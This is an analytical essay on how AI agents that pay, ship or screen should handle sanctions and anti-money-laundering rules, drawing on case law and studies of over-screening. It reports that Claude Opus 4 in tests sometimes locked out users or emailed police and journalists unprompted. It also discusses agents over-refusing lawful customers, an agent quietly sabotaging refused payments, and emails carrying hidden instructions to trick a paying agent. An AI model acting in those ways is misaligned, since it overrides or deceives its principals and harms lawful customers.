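A deployer can also control what an agent sees. It could remove ownership details from supplier records before the agent reads them, tell a summarizing agent to omit "speculation" about customers, or erase the agent's memory after every task.

Under a no-fault rule, such a design does little to help the deployer. Barnes Richardson describes an importer, YVC, whose Chinese supplier filed its customs paperwork. YVC said it did not know the paperwork listed Sri Lanka as the goods' origin. CBP held it responsible anyway, because the law on evading these duties imposed strict liability. YVC had not asked for a profile of the factory or checked what it could produce. A search might also have found the website of a Chinese logistics company involved in the scheme, which advertised that it moved Chinese goods through Sri Lanka.

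Deployers are more tempted to stay ignorant when liability depends on knowledge, because willful blindness applies only to those that already suspect a particular fact. BIS's guidance is broader and covers any information that reaches a company in the normal course of business. A practical test, then, is whether the information would have reached the employee whose job the agent now does. If a purchasing clerk used to read suppliers' emails, the deployer needs a good reason to keep those emails from the agent.

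A deployer may have good reason to keep outside mail away from any agent that controls a bank account, because an email may contain hidden instructions meant to trick the agent into sending money. A second agent with no power to pay could read the mail and pass on any doubts about ownership. When the deployer imposes a restriction, it should write down its reason and check whether a narrower restriction would work.

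O'Keefe et al. point out that American corporate law requires directors to obey the law themselves and to monitor for violations by others who act for the company. A board that approves AI agents that have no way to report a suspected violation would have trouble showing that it monitors those agents.

An agent can read everything and still leave the company uninformed if its doubts never reach anyone. BIS warns that a company without clear procedures for passing what employees know to responsible senior officials may be blinding itself. The same reasoning applies to an agent that can pay, ship and search but can't contact a compliance officer.

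## Proceeding, holding, declining or reporting

An agent that can contact a compliance officer can make a payment, refuse it, carry out only part of the instruction, or hold the transaction while a person reviews it. It is up to the principal to apply for a license, freeze property or report to the government, though the agent usually prepares the paperwork.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
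|---|---|---|
| Proceed, with a record | The agent has finished the required checks and no red flag is open | A register confirms who owns the supplier |
| Proceed in part | The doubt affects only some of the job | The agent pays nine invoices in a batch and holds the tenth |
| Hold for a person | More evidence could settle an open red flag | The supplier names its owner but sends no documents |
| Decline | The doubt remains, and the principal holds nothing in which a listed party may have an interest | A new customer won't say who will use a machine |
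| Freeze and report | A listed party has an interest in money or goods that the principal holds | A listed man owns a customer that has paid a deposit |
| Apply for a license | The rule forbids the deal, but officials can permit it | The principal owes money to a company that has since come under sanctions |
| Disclose | The principal has already broken the rule | The agent finds that it paid a listed man's company last month |

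An agent can proceed with part of a transaction only if that part is lawful by itself. If listed parties own 55 percent of a buyer, the agent can't sell the buyer 45 percent of the order, because OFAC treats the whole company as blocked.

Each hold needs a named reviewer and a deadline. Otherwise it can last until the supplier gives up, even though no one decided to refuse. OFAC's *If my financial institution receives a wire going to an embassy* accepts that screening software may take time to produce an answer, and tells banks not to complete a transaction before they finish the analysis.

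Before anyone applies for a license, the agent should check whether the deal is already covered by a general license, which permits a class of transactions without an application. After the United States sanctioned Lukoil in October 2025, OFAC issued general licenses for some dealings with the company's international arm. Two of them, now numbered 128D and 131K, have different terms and expiration dates. The letters mark successive revisions. An agent that read only the sanctions list would refuse some payments that these licenses allow, and one that relied on an old version of a license might make a payment that is no longer lawful.

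Enzer and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance how they will report their own violations to OFAC, because an agent can make many payments before anyone notices the first violation.

### When sending the money back is illegal

Suppose a customer pays the manufacturer a $40,000 deposit for a milling machine. Before the machine ships, the agent discovers that a man on the sanctions list owns 60 percent of the customer. An agent trained to refuse illegal orders might cancel the sale and return the deposit. Under American sanctions, the refund would be a violation because it would transfer $40,000 to a blocked company.

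The manufacturer has to block the money instead. It still belongs to the customer, but nobody may use it without OFAC's permission. According to OFAC's *How does a financial institution block an account or a funds transfer?* (2002, updated October 2026), the funds go into a separate, interest-bearing account at a US financial institution. The holder must report them within 10 business days. Anyone holding blocked property on June 30 must also file a yearly report with OFAC by September 30.

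If a customer tells an American bank to pay a blocked company, OFAC requires the bank to take the money from the customer's account and put it in a blocked account. Once the bank has received the order, the customer can't cancel it unless OFAC agrees. If the customer only asks whether such a payment is allowed, the bank can answer without freezing anything, because the customer has given no instruction. An agent that takes orders in conversation must distinguish "Can I pay this company?" from "Pay this company", since the second can leave the customer without access to the money for years.

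Some transactions are illegal even though no blocked person has an interest in them. A bank rejects such a transaction and returns the money. FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, from the manual that American bank examiners use, gives the example of a payment between two unlisted companies for an export to Sudan when the United States banned most trade with that country. The bank must also report the rejection. OFAC's *Reports on rejected transactions* applies this duty to every US person, including a manufacturer.

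Wachovia, an American bank, rejected a payment involving a person listed for terrorism when it should have blocked the money. It reported its own mistake, but Burns (2007) notes that OFAC still fined it $11,000, then the maximum for one violation. Two other companies in the same batch of penalties paid less per violation, although they had made several illegal shipments and had not reported themselves.

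The unpaid $18,000 invoice is less straightforward than the deposit because the manufacturer owes the supplier money but isn't holding money the supplier gave it. OFAC's regulations count debts as property and define an interest in property to include almost any interest, "direct or indirect, present, future or contingent". The agent should stop the payment and let the manufacturer's lawyers decide whether the $18,000 has to go into a blocked account. It also shouldn't return the machine parts.

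Many ordering systems automatically refund the customer when someone cancels an order. If an agent can refuse an order only by cancelling it, the agent could break the law by triggering that refund. It needs a separate command that stops all processing without moving any money or goods.

A mistaken freeze is easier to undo than a mistaken payment, but the innocent owner of the money can't undo it alone. If a company froze property because of mistaken identity or a typing error, OFAC allows it to release the property and file a report. The company may also ask OFAC to approve the release first, but no one else may ask. A customer with the same name as a listed person therefore depends on the company that made the mistake to review the evidence. That company risks a penalty if it releases the money and the customer turns out to be the listed person, which gives it a reason to review the evidence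 slowly.

### A bank that waited for permission

English courts have decided several cases about banks that did not follow a customer's instructions, or that followed them when they shouldn't have. Jayesh Shah, a businessman based in Zimbabwe, had about $28 million with HSBC's private bank in London. In September 2006 he told the bank to return it to his account in Geneva. HSBC suspected that the money came from crime, so it reported this to the Serious Organised Crime Agency (SOCA) and asked for consent to make the transfer. It told Shah only that it was "complying with its UK statutory obligations". Consent arrived on October 2, and HSBC sent the money the next day.

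Holding a much smaller payment did more damage. While the bank was holding the $28 million, Shah told it to pay $7,282.50 to a former employee, and it held that payment too. The former employee, still unpaid, told the Zimbabwean police that Shah was suspected of money laundering. Zimbabwe's central bank later seized Shah's investments, and he sued HSBC for more than $300 million.

Shah lost at a trial that ended in 2012, after the case had gone to the Court of Appeal twice on preliminary points (Brett Wilson, *Claim against bank arising from suspicious activity reports fails*). By then both sides accepted that the money was clean, so HSBC would have committed no crime by sending it. The trial judge nevertheless held that the contract contained an unwritten term allowing the bank to refuse a payment while it suspected money laundering and had no official consent (Supperstone, 2012, *Shah &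 Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd*). He also found that the delays had not caused the losses. The central bank had its own concerns about Shah, and HSBC was not responsible for what the central bank or the former employee did.

The judge held that the suspicion that counted as the bank's was that of Michael Wigley, the officer to whom HSBC's staff sent such reports. He accepted that Wigley had formed his own suspicion before writing to SOCA each time. If an AI agent stops a transfer and no person ever suspects anything, the bank may struggle to show that it had the suspicion its defense depends on. A prompt human review would protect both the bank and the customer.

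HSBC delayed two more of Shah's transfers in February 2007. Wigley testified that the bank reported these only because it had reported the first two. An agent with a shared file of red flags could likewise keep filing reports indefinitely, treating its own earlier suspicion as new evidence. The file should record where each suspicion came from, so that the agent doesn't count the same one twice.

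British law limits how long this kind of hold can last, and few companies set as firm a limit on their own review queues. The bank can go ahead if the authorities don't refuse consent within seven working days. If they refuse, it must wait up to another 31 days, although courts can now extend that period.

### When a bank must pause and when it must obey

In *Barclays Bank v Quincecare* (1988), a company's chairman diverted most of a £400,000 loan. The judge held that a bank must not carry out a payment instruction if it has reasonable grounds to believe the person giving it is defrauding the customer. Barclays won because it had no such grounds. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court held the London arm of Daiwa, a Japanese financial group, liable for breaching this duty. It had paid out about $204 million on the orders of a man who was defrauding his own company.

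Many lawyers thought this duty might also protect customers who had been tricked into giving the order themselves. Fiona Philipp and her husband believed they were moving £700,000 to "safe accounts" in the United Arab Emirates, and lost all of it to criminals. She argued that Barclays should have refused to send the money. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that the bank had no duty to refuse. A bank must promptly make the payments its customer orders if the account has the money, and it is up to the customer to judge whether a payment is wise.

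The court explained *Quincecare* as a case about authority. A company's director may sign payment orders for the company, but has no authority to use them to steal from it. If a bank has reason to think a director is doing this, it must check with the company before paying. When customers give the order themselves, the bank has nobody else to check with. Barclays had telephoned Mrs. Philipp before each transfer, and both times she confirmed she wanted to go ahead.

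The ruling left open only the claim that Barclays should have tried sooner to get the money back. Courts have since considered how far such a duty goes. 3VB's *Santander secures landmark APP fraud victory* describes a 2025 appeal decision which held that the bank receiving stolen money does not owe this duty to another bank's customer. Freshfields' *Further developments on the retrieval duty in the context of APP fraud* reports that, in a later case against Starling Bank, a judge let a claim against the sending bank go to trial.

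An AI agent at a company is usually closer to *Quincecare* than to *Philipp*, since it takes orders from employees. If a purchasing manager tells it to pay a supplier he appears to secretly own, it should ask someone above him. If the owner of a one-person business tells it to buy an overpriced machine, it can warn her, but it should then buy the machine. As Mrs. Philipp's phone calls show, asking a deceived person "Are you sure?" adds very little. A question is more useful if it includes a fact the person doesn't have, such as the name on the receiving account.

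Parliament later allowed British payment firms to delay suspicious payments for longer. Since October 2024, a firm may delay a payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the payer. Unless the law forbids it, the firm must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons for it and what information would help.

### Payment withheld because of sanctions

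The leading British case on sanctions and unpaid debts concerns planes that Irish companies leased to two Russian airlines between 2005 and 2014. As security, the companies held 12 letters of credit, which are a bank's promise to pay when it receives the right documents. A Russian bank had issued the letters and the London branch of UniCredit, a German bank, had confirmed them, so UniCredit owed the money. On March 1, 2022, Britain extended a ban on financing military goods for Russia to cover civilian aircraft. The Irish companies ended the leases, most of the planes stayed in Russia, and UniCredit refused to pay until it had a license. One of the companies, Celestial, was owed $68 million, according to the ICC, a business organization that writes the standard rules for letters of credit.

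UniCredit got its licenses and paid. The parties went on fighting over interest and legal costs, and three courts gave three different answers:

| Court | Did sanctions forbid payment without a license? | Would a mistaken but reasonable belief have protected the bank? |
|---|---|---|
| High Court (2023) | No | Yes, but this belief was unreasonable |
| Court of Appeal (2024) | Yes | Not against a claim for an unpaid debt |
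| Supreme Court (2026) | Yes | Yes, including against interest and costs |

In *UniCredit Bank GmbH, London Branch v Constitution Aircraft Leasing (Ireland) 3 Ltd* (2026), the UK Supreme Court held that the regulation covered any payment connected as a matter of fact with an arrangement to make aircraft available in Russia, however little it helped Russia. The court rejected the Irish companies' sensible argument that paying them would not have helped Russia, since they wanted their planes back. Parliament had made the prohibition broad and relied on licenses to let harmless payments through. The court reasoned that officials should decide which payments are harmless because a bank doesn't know the wider circumstances.

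An AI agent sees even less of it. If the agent reasons that a payment is technically forbidden but plainly harmless, it may be right about the harm. That would be a good reason to apply for a license, but it doesn't entitle the agent to grant an exception.

UniCredit had also relied on American sanctions, but the Court of Appeal held that these were no excuse because the bank had not made reasonable efforts to get an American license. Global Sanctions' *UK Supreme Court judgment in Celestial Aviation appeal* (2026) notes that the bank did not appeal on this point. Peters & Peters' *Mischief managed* draws the lesson that a ban suspends the debt and the parties must make reasonable efforts to obtain a license. An agent that stops such a payment should therefore also help to seek a license.

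The ruling harms people who were relying on being paid. HFW's *The Celestial Judgment* argues that the ruling weakens letters of credit as security, because their value lies in prompt payment whatever happens to the underlying deal.

### Protection for refusing and for proceeding

Several sanctions laws protect people who refuse in good faith and turn out to be wrong. Section 44 of Britain's Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 protects them if they reasonably believed they were complying with sanctions. The Supreme Court interpreted section 44 in the UniCredit case but didn't need to do so to decide it, so its interpretation doesn't strictly bind lower courts, though they will probably follow it. The EU's asset-freeze regulation on Russia protects a good-faith refusal unless it resulted from negligence. The American emergency-powers statute protects people from liability in court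 for anything "done or omitted in good faith" in reliance on the sanctions, and doesn't expressly require their belief to be reasonable.

People who *proceed* in good faith get much less protection, except in the EU:

| Sanctions law | Wrongly refuses in good faith | Wrongly pays in good faith |
|---|---|---|
| US | Protected from lawsuits | Can face a civil fine, however careful |
| UK | Protected from lawsuits if the belief was reasonable | Can face a civil fine, however careful |
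| EU | Protected unless negligent | Protected if it had no reasonable cause to suspect |

This gap pushes deployers toward refusal. In the earlier payments example, a wrongful refusal cost $2,000 and a missed violation $380,000, giving a refusal threshold of 0.52 percent. Suppose $1,500 of the $2,000 falls on the supplier. If the supplier can sue for its losses, the deployer has to take them into account. If it can't, a deployer that considers only its own losses will put the cost of a wrongful refusal at $500. The threshold then falls to 0.13 percent, so the agent will refuse a supplier at about a quarter of the earlier level of risk.

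The gap has a respectable defense. Money that reaches a listed person is gone, while an unpaid debt can be paid later, as UniCredit's was. The UK Supreme Court also reasoned that sanctions might fail if people had to pay despite believing that the sanctions forbade it. These arguments are strongest when refusals are short and the unpaid party can afford to wait. An aircraft-leasing company can usually survive a delay that would close a machine shop, and a customer whom a business turns away has no debt to collect later.

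A better arrangement would also protect people who make specified checks, find nothing and pay. OFAC already offers similar protection to banks that only pass a payment along between other banks. A payment involving a blocked company is still a violation, but OFAC has promised not to take enforcement action against such a bank if it has no direct relationship with the company and neither knows nor has reason to know who owns it. No comparable protection covers a manufacturer that checks its suppliers carefully. Until one does, a deployer can narrow the gap by counting the supplier's losses when it sets the threshold.

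### When refusing is illegal

An agent can also break the law by refusing. American antiboycott rules forbid US companies from joining foreign boycotts that the United States does not support, chiefly the Arab League's boycott of Israel. If a customer's purchase order bars Israeli parts and the manufacturer's agent replaces an Israeli supplier to comply, the manufacturer has probably violated the rules. Even if the manufacturer ignores the request, it may have to report it to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

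A cautious agent could easily get this wrong, because it has learned to check blacklists and avoid the companies on them, and a foreign government's boycott list looks like any other blacklist. The agent needs to know which governments' lists its principal must obey and which it is forbidden to obey.

Europe has a similar law aimed at the United States. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions on Iran and Cuba, unless the European Commission authorizes them to. In November 2018, the United States put Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, back on its sanctions list. Telekom Deutschland, a German phone company, then canceled the phone and internet contracts of the bank's Hamburg branch without giving a reason. Its parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The maximum German fine for breaking the blocking statute was €500,000,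 so the company risked losing far more money by defying the American sanctions.

In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that the statute applied even though no American official had ordered Telekom to do anything. A company may generally end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was obeying the American sanctions, it has to prove that it wasn't. A court can then cancel the termination unless that would harm the company disproportionately, and it should consider whether the company asked the Commission for an exemption. The Court of Justice left the German court to decide whether the harm would be disproportionate.

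Telekom's silence left the bank to argue from timing. An AI agent would probably have written "customer is on the US sanctions list" in its log, which is close to a confession. Deleting the reason would be the wrong lesson to draw. The agent should recognize a conflict between two countries' laws, hold the cancellation and send the question to a lawyer who can ask for the exemption. (The EU restored its own sanctions on major Iranian banks in September 2025, so today the two legal systems agree about many Iranian customers. They still disagree about Cuba.)

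Discrimination law sets a more general limit. An 1866 federal statute gives everyone in the United States the same right to make contracts regardless of race, and the Supreme Court has read "race" to include ancestry and ethnic characteristics. Britain's Equality Act covers nationality and national origin, and also some neutral-looking policies that disadvantage one group without good reason. American sanctions on Iran do not forbid selling a laptop to a woman in Los Angeles merely because her parents were born in Tehran. An agent that refuses her because of her name is not complying with sanctions, and its deployer would have trouble arguing that the agent's belief was reasonable.

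### What the agent owes its principal

The agent should tell its principal promptly when it stops. A supplier expecting payment on Friday can often wait until Monday if somebody calls, and a manufacturer that learns of the problem on Thursday can find another source of parts. The notice should go to someone who can act on it, but not to the employee who gave the instruction if the agent suspects that employee.

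The agent should give reasons that the principal can answer. If it writes "A company register lists a man with the same name as a sanctioned person as the supplier's owner, and I could not find his date of birth", the principal knows which document to ask for. "This payment violates our compliance policy" would leave the principal guessing. American credit law similarly requires a lender that turns down an application to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The agent should also say what it did, including whether any money has moved.

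The principal then needs a way to supply the missing evidence and get a decision. Suppose the supplier sends a passport with a different date of birth from the listed man's. If its instructions allow, the agent should check the passport and release the payment. Otherwise it should pass the evidence to the reviewer. A reviewer who overrules the agent should sign the decision. The agent can accept a signed decision on a disputed question of fact, as an employee would, but it should still decline if the reviewer concedes that the listed man owns the supplier and orders the payment anyway.

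An agent that refuses a transaction must not also sabotage it by entering a wrong account number so that the payment bounces, pretending that the system is down, or quietly putting the invoice at the bottom of the queue. An employee who declines openly leaves the employer free to consult a lawyer, correct a mistake or find that the employee was right. Sabotage takes those options away, and if the agent has the facts wrong, nobody knows to correct it. It also makes the log unreliable, and the log is the principal's best evidence of having acted with care.

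### When the law forbids an explanation

Shah's second complaint against HSBC was that it wouldn't explain itself. Zimbabwe's central bank was demanding details of the investigation, and he had none to give. He asked HSBC for the agency's name, the reports' reference numbers and the facts behind them. The judge held that HSBC was right to refuse. British law made it a crime, known as tipping off, to reveal a report in a way likely to prejudice an investigation. American law likewise forbids banks that file a suspicious activity report from telling the people involved.

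The problem remains even if the customer is innocent, because a bank rarely knows whether the police have opened an investigation, and the real target may be the person who sent the customer the money. The police were investigating Shah's affairs from September 2006 until at least March 2007, and the detective in charge testified that any of the answers Shah wanted would probably have damaged the inquiry.

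Unlike the manufacturer's agent, a bank's AI agent that chats with customers should therefore tell the bank everything and tell the customer as little as the law requires. It can say that it can't complete the payment yet and can't discuss why, but it should not invent a technical fault. It should use the same words for every unexplained delay, because a phrase that appears only after a suspicion report reveals that a report was made. HSBC's reference to its "statutory obligations" was enough for Shah to work out within weeks which law was involved.

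An agent should keep a hold secret only as far as a rule requires. Once a bank has confirmed that a customer is on the sanctions list, for example, OFAC sees "no reason not to explain that to the customer". Most agents that pay invoices or book freight don't work for banks, and will usually be free to explain a hold to the supplier as well as to their principal.

### Whether an AI agent should report on its own initiative

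The principal makes the reports described so far, and the agent only helps to prepare them. Contacting the authorities without the principal's approval is much more controversial. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described this happening in tests that simulated serious wrongdoing. When the model had access to a company's systems and was told to take initiative, it sometimes locked users out or emailed journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if the agent had incomplete or misleading information, as an agent that can't see who owns a supplier normally does.

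One argument against reporting is the number of false accusations it would produce. In the payments example, an agent that reported every supplier that failed the $20 inquiry would accuse about 1,000 innocent suppliers a year and 43 guilty ones. A competitor could also plant a forged email to trigger a report. And if principals expect their agents to inform on them, they will give the agents less to read, and the agents will miss more violations.

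Most people accept that banks report customers on suspicion alone, but those reports have safeguards. A legislature decided that banks should make them, specialized agencies receive them in confidence, and someone like Wigley reads what staff send before it leaves the bank. An agent that emails the police on its own skips all of these safeguards.

The best argument for reporting comes from cases where the people in charge are the wrongdoers, as they allegedly were in the server case, where the manufacturer's co-founder is among the accused. An AI agent's refusal would have accomplished little there, because an employee could have completed the shipment by hand. Human whistleblowers report this kind of wrongdoing, and American law protects many of them and pays rewards to some.

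Anthropic's constitution for its models, published in January 2026, says an AI might in principle be right to report severe misconduct after exhausting other options. For now, it tells Claude to rule out unauthorized reporting because Claude's judgment isn't good enough, mistakes can do serious harm, and society has no system for handling such reports.

That is the right default for invoices, customs declarations and most exports. A deployer can answer much of the objection by openly giving the agent, in advance, a second reporting channel that management doesn't control, such as the board's audit committee or an outside law firm. For goods that could kill many people, there is a case for letting that channel lead to a regulator, as long as the principal knows about it from the start.

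An agent that is not allowed to report a violation can still refuse to hide it. It should not backdate a log, leave a blocked deposit out of the annual report or draft a false answer to an investigator's question. If the government lawfully demands the records, they should show what the agent saw, what it told its principal and what the principal told it to do.

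## What over-screening does to lawful customers

A lawful customer whom an agent turns away will usually never see those records, and may never learn that a check went wrong. Sergio Ramirez found out from a car salesman. In February 2011 he went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law, chose a Maxima and agreed on a price. The dealership then ran a credit check, and the report from TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus, carried an alert that his name matched one on OFAC's sanctions list. The salesman told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell him the car because his name was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought it in her own name.

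TransUnion's software compared only first and last names, according to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). This is over-screening, meaning checks or refusals beyond what the law requires and the risk justifies. It also did little for national security, because if Ramirez had been a drug trafficker, he could still have driven his wife's car.

He sued on behalf of the 8,185 people to whom TransUnion had sent a similar letter during about seven months of 2011. The jury awarded each of them about $7,300, or more than $60 million in total. An appeals court found that TransUnion had falsely labeled all of them, but cut the total to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 people whose alerts TransUnion had sent to businesses could recover damages for its careless procedures. The majority compared the alerts on the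 other 6,332 to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

TransUnion settled for $9 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the deal in *Ramirez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2022), noting that about 1,900 people would get a little over $2,200 each. Legal fees, expenses and a separate award to Ramirez took roughly half the fund.

The class included only people who had requested their credit files during those months, so TransUnion probably mislabeled many more. Nobody established what share of its customers' credit checks produced a false alert, or how many of the 1,853 lost a sale.

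TransUnion already knew about the problem. In 2005 Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, had sued because the bureau matched her with Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. The jury added a handwritten note to its verdict urging TransUnion to completely revamp its practices. The bureau began requiring identical names and changed "match" to "potential match", but it still didn't compare birth dates.

That comparison would have taken almost no effort. If birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, two people with the same name have about a 1 in 18,000 chance of sharing a birth date. Comparing full dates would probably have cleared all 8,185 people, or all but one. With only the year of birth, the chance of a match is 1 in 50, and about 160 people would still have needed another check.

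### How many alerts are false

Compliance specialists commonly estimate that more than 90 percent of sanctions alerts are false. The figure is rough because the share depends on a company's customers and how loosely its software matches names. It is also a poor guide to how many customers are harmed. A system whose alerts are 99 percent false might stop only one customer in a thousand, and staff may clear most of those within minutes. Customers are harmed when a company refuses them on the alert alone, as the dealership did, or leaves them waiting.

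Language models can reduce false alerts. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield 2025) compared four large models with the "fuzzy matching" that most screening software uses, which scores how similar two strings of text are. The test paired each of 260 organization names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists with an identical copy, an unrelated string, a variant that should match (such as "Ltd." for "Limited") and a near miss that should not (such as "Haven Banking Co." for "Havin Bank Limited"). On average, the large models produced 92 percent fewer false matches than the best fuzzy method and found 11 percent more true matches. Smaller, cheaper models cut false matches by 80 percent.

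If a 92 percent reduction carried over to the company with a million payments, its 20,000 false alerts a year would fall to about 1,600. It may not carry over, because half the pairs in the test were true matches, which are rare in a real payments system. GPT-4o wrote the variants and near misses that other language models then judged, and all of these models may have similar criteria for a near miss. The large models are also slow, taking three minutes for 400 comparisons that fuzzy matching finished in seven thousandths of a second. Allen and Hatfield let the fuzzy method decide the easy cases and sent only the doubtful ones to a model, which cut the time by 45 percent with no loss of accuracy.

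None of this would have helped Ramirez, because that design counts two identical names as a match and never sends them to the language model. A better comparison of names can't distinguish two people who share a name, so an agent needs a second fact, such as a birth date or an address.

### Whose names match more often

A person's risk of a false alert depends on how many people on the list have a similar name. The risk is therefore higher for people from countries with many listed parties, and higher still where a few names are very common. Spelling also raises the risk, because an Arabic or Russian name can have several spellings in the Roman alphabet, and software that matches all of them will also match more names that belong to other people.

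Allen and Hatfield say that Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common original languages of the names on OFAC's lists, and that standardizing spellings works less well for names from those languages. But they tested only organizations' names, from ten countries including Canada, France and Australia, because they considered individuals' transliterated names beyond the test's scope. The 92 percent figure therefore does not cover the people who probably need the improvement most.

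Direct evidence of unequal treatment is thin. The Institute for Social Policy and Understanding, an American research group, reported in 2023 that about a quarter of Muslims in its national survey had had trouble with banks, roughly twice the share in the general public. The survey relied on self-reports and could not establish how many of the problems began with a name match. The two best-known plaintiffs to sue TransUnion both had Spanish surnames, but two lawsuits are too few to show a pattern. The way name matching works gives good reason to expect a difference between groups, but the size of that difference is unknown. A company could measure it from its own alerts.

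### Charities, aid and medicine

Charities that work in war zones send money to the places that banks most want to avoid. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, an American advocacy group, published a telephone survey of 305 US nonprofits, chosen at random from those working abroad. Two-thirds had had trouble with banks. Delayed transfers affected 37 percent, higher fees affected 33 percent, and about 10 percent had lost an account. About 42 percent had at times carried cash instead, which is more dangerous for their staff and much harder for investigators to trace.

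The survey used a random sample, which is rare in this field, but it is nearly ten years old, relied on charities to report their own problems, and did not compare those charities with other small organizations that send money abroad. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, looked at 18 American-funded aid projects. Seven had met delays or refusals, and the organizations running 15 of the 18 had met them at some point in the previous five years. The office chose the projects itself, so those shares do not describe aid projects in general.

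"De-risking" is banks' term for dropping a whole category of customers. The Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) concluded that the customers most affected were small money transmitters, nonprofits working in dangerous places and foreign banks that sent few payments, and that the main reason banks dropped them was profitability. A charity that sends a few payments a year to Syria may need more checking than a manufacturer that sends thousands to Germany, and it pays the bank far less.

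The most prominent official reports on medicine come from the United Nations. In 2022, Alena Douhan, then the UN Human Rights Council's special rapporteur on unilateral sanctions, devoted a report to "overcompliance", in which companies avoid even trade that sanctions allow. She and other UN experts had earlier raised the case of Iranians with epidermolysis bullosa, a disease in which slight contact blisters the skin. A Swedish manufacturer had stopped supplying the soft dressings they used, although American sanctions exempted medical goods. The Council created Douhan's post to document the harm that such sanctions do, and much of her evidence came from testimony and from governments under sanctions. Her evidence shows that these refusals happen, but not how often.

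### Exporters whose banks were cut off

The best measurements concern businesses that nobody had accused of anything. A small bank in Bosnia usually has no account with a bank in Germany, so it sends payments there through a larger "correspondent" bank that deals with both countries and also issues letters of credit. In June 2014 the United States fined BNP Paribas, a large French correspondent, $8.9 billion for violating sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran. BNP Paribas had set aside only $1.1 billion for such costs. Many correspondents then dropped small foreign banks.

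*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 23 banks in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey about the correspondent banks they had lost. It then compared exporters in towns where at least one bank branch had lost a correspondent with similar exporters in towns where none had yet. The matched sample covered 23,751 firms from 2011 to 2020. *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (IPP Media, 2024), a column by two of the same researchers, gives figures from a later version of the study, which linked each firm to its own main bank.

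| Compared with similar unaffected firms | By town (2023 version) | By the firm's own bank (2024 column) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exporting, right after the loss | 3.8 points lower | 5.2 points lower |
| Chance of exporting, four years later | 35.2 points lower | 19.8 points lower |
| Export revenue | 53 percent lower after two years | 57 percent lower after four years |

Firms replaced only part of the lost exports with sales at home. In the 2023 version, their workforces were 11.8 percent smaller after four years. According to the abstract of the forthcoming journal article by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, small and medium-sized firms in particular lost exports, and some firms closed.

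The damage was large, but its size is uncertain. The two estimates for four years later differ widely, and a simpler calculation in the 2023 version gave a drop of about 11 points. One of its two main statistical methods also found small differences between the groups before any correspondent had left. The loss may have spread beyond the affected towns. Exporters elsewhere became slightly less likely to export when many others in their industry had been cut off, perhaps because foreign buyers switched to suppliers in another country.

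The study also can't separate genuine exports from fraudulent ones. Criminals use false invoices to disguise payments as trade, so some of the exports that disappeared may have existed only on paper. But job losses suggest that much of the trade was real.

### Why refusing costs the refuser so little

Borchert and colleagues asked local banks why the correspondents had left. Of the 131 banks invited, 91 banks in 28 countries answered. The most common main reason, at 37 percent, was that the business did not justify the cost of extra checks on customers. Stricter enforcement came next at 32 percent, and only 3 percent blamed weaker demand from their own customers.

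A correspondent bank can therefore drop a customer it does not suspect of wrongdoing. Suppose an account earns the bank $60,000 a year and costs $20,000 to check. If fear of fines leads the bank to spend $75,000 on checks instead, it loses $15,000 a year by keeping the account, even if it is certain the customer is honest.

Fear of missing a violation adds to this. When a bank pays someone on a sanctions list, a regulator publishes the date, the amount and the fine. When it turns away an honest charity, no agency records the refusal, and the bank loses only a small fee. The charity may not learn the reason, and good-faith protections often stop it from suing. A compliance officer can lose their job over one prohibited payment but will rarely hear again from customers the bank turned away.

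Uncertain rules already make companies too careful, and when they over-screen, the harm falls on their customers. The Nissan dealership lost almost nothing by refusing Ramirez, since it sold the car anyway, but he was embarrassed in front of his father-in-law and canceled a trip to Mexico.

### When more reports carry less information

Heavy penalties can also undermine enforcement. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) presents the first formal model of how banks report suspected money laundering. In the model, banks monitor transactions and report suspicious ones, the authorities use the reports to choose whom to investigate, and banks that fail to report laundering pay a fine. If the fine is too high, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions they barely suspect. The authorities can't tell which reports the bank took seriously, so the reports become less useful for choosing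 whom to investigate.

Suppose a bank has 100 highly suspicious transactions, of which 50 percent are criminal, 1,000 mildly suspicious ones, of which 5 percent are criminal, and 50,000 faintly odd ones, of which 0.1 percent are criminal. Each group therefore contains 50 crimes. A report costs the bank $50, so it reports a transaction whenever the probability of a crime times the fine exceeds $50. The authorities can investigate only 500 reports and must pick them at random.

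| Fine for a missed crime | What the bank reports | Reports | Crimes among them | Crimes investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $500 | The highly suspicious | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $5,000 | The mildly suspicious too | 1,100 | 100 | About 45 |
| $100,000 | Everything odd | 51,100 | 150 | 1 or 2 |

Some penalty is necessary because without one the bank reports nothing. But when the penalty is $100,000, the authorities find almost none of the crimes from the reports, even though every crime is in them. Takáts (2011) writes that more reports can mean less information. Takáts's suggested remedies include lower fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

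The evidence on whether giving banks more discretion reduces over-reporting is mixed. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, describe how the United States and Europe replaced fixed reporting rules with banks' own risk judgments, partly to reduce excessive reporting. In most countries, though not the Netherlands, the number of reports rose and their quality fell because banks feared sanctions for failing to report.

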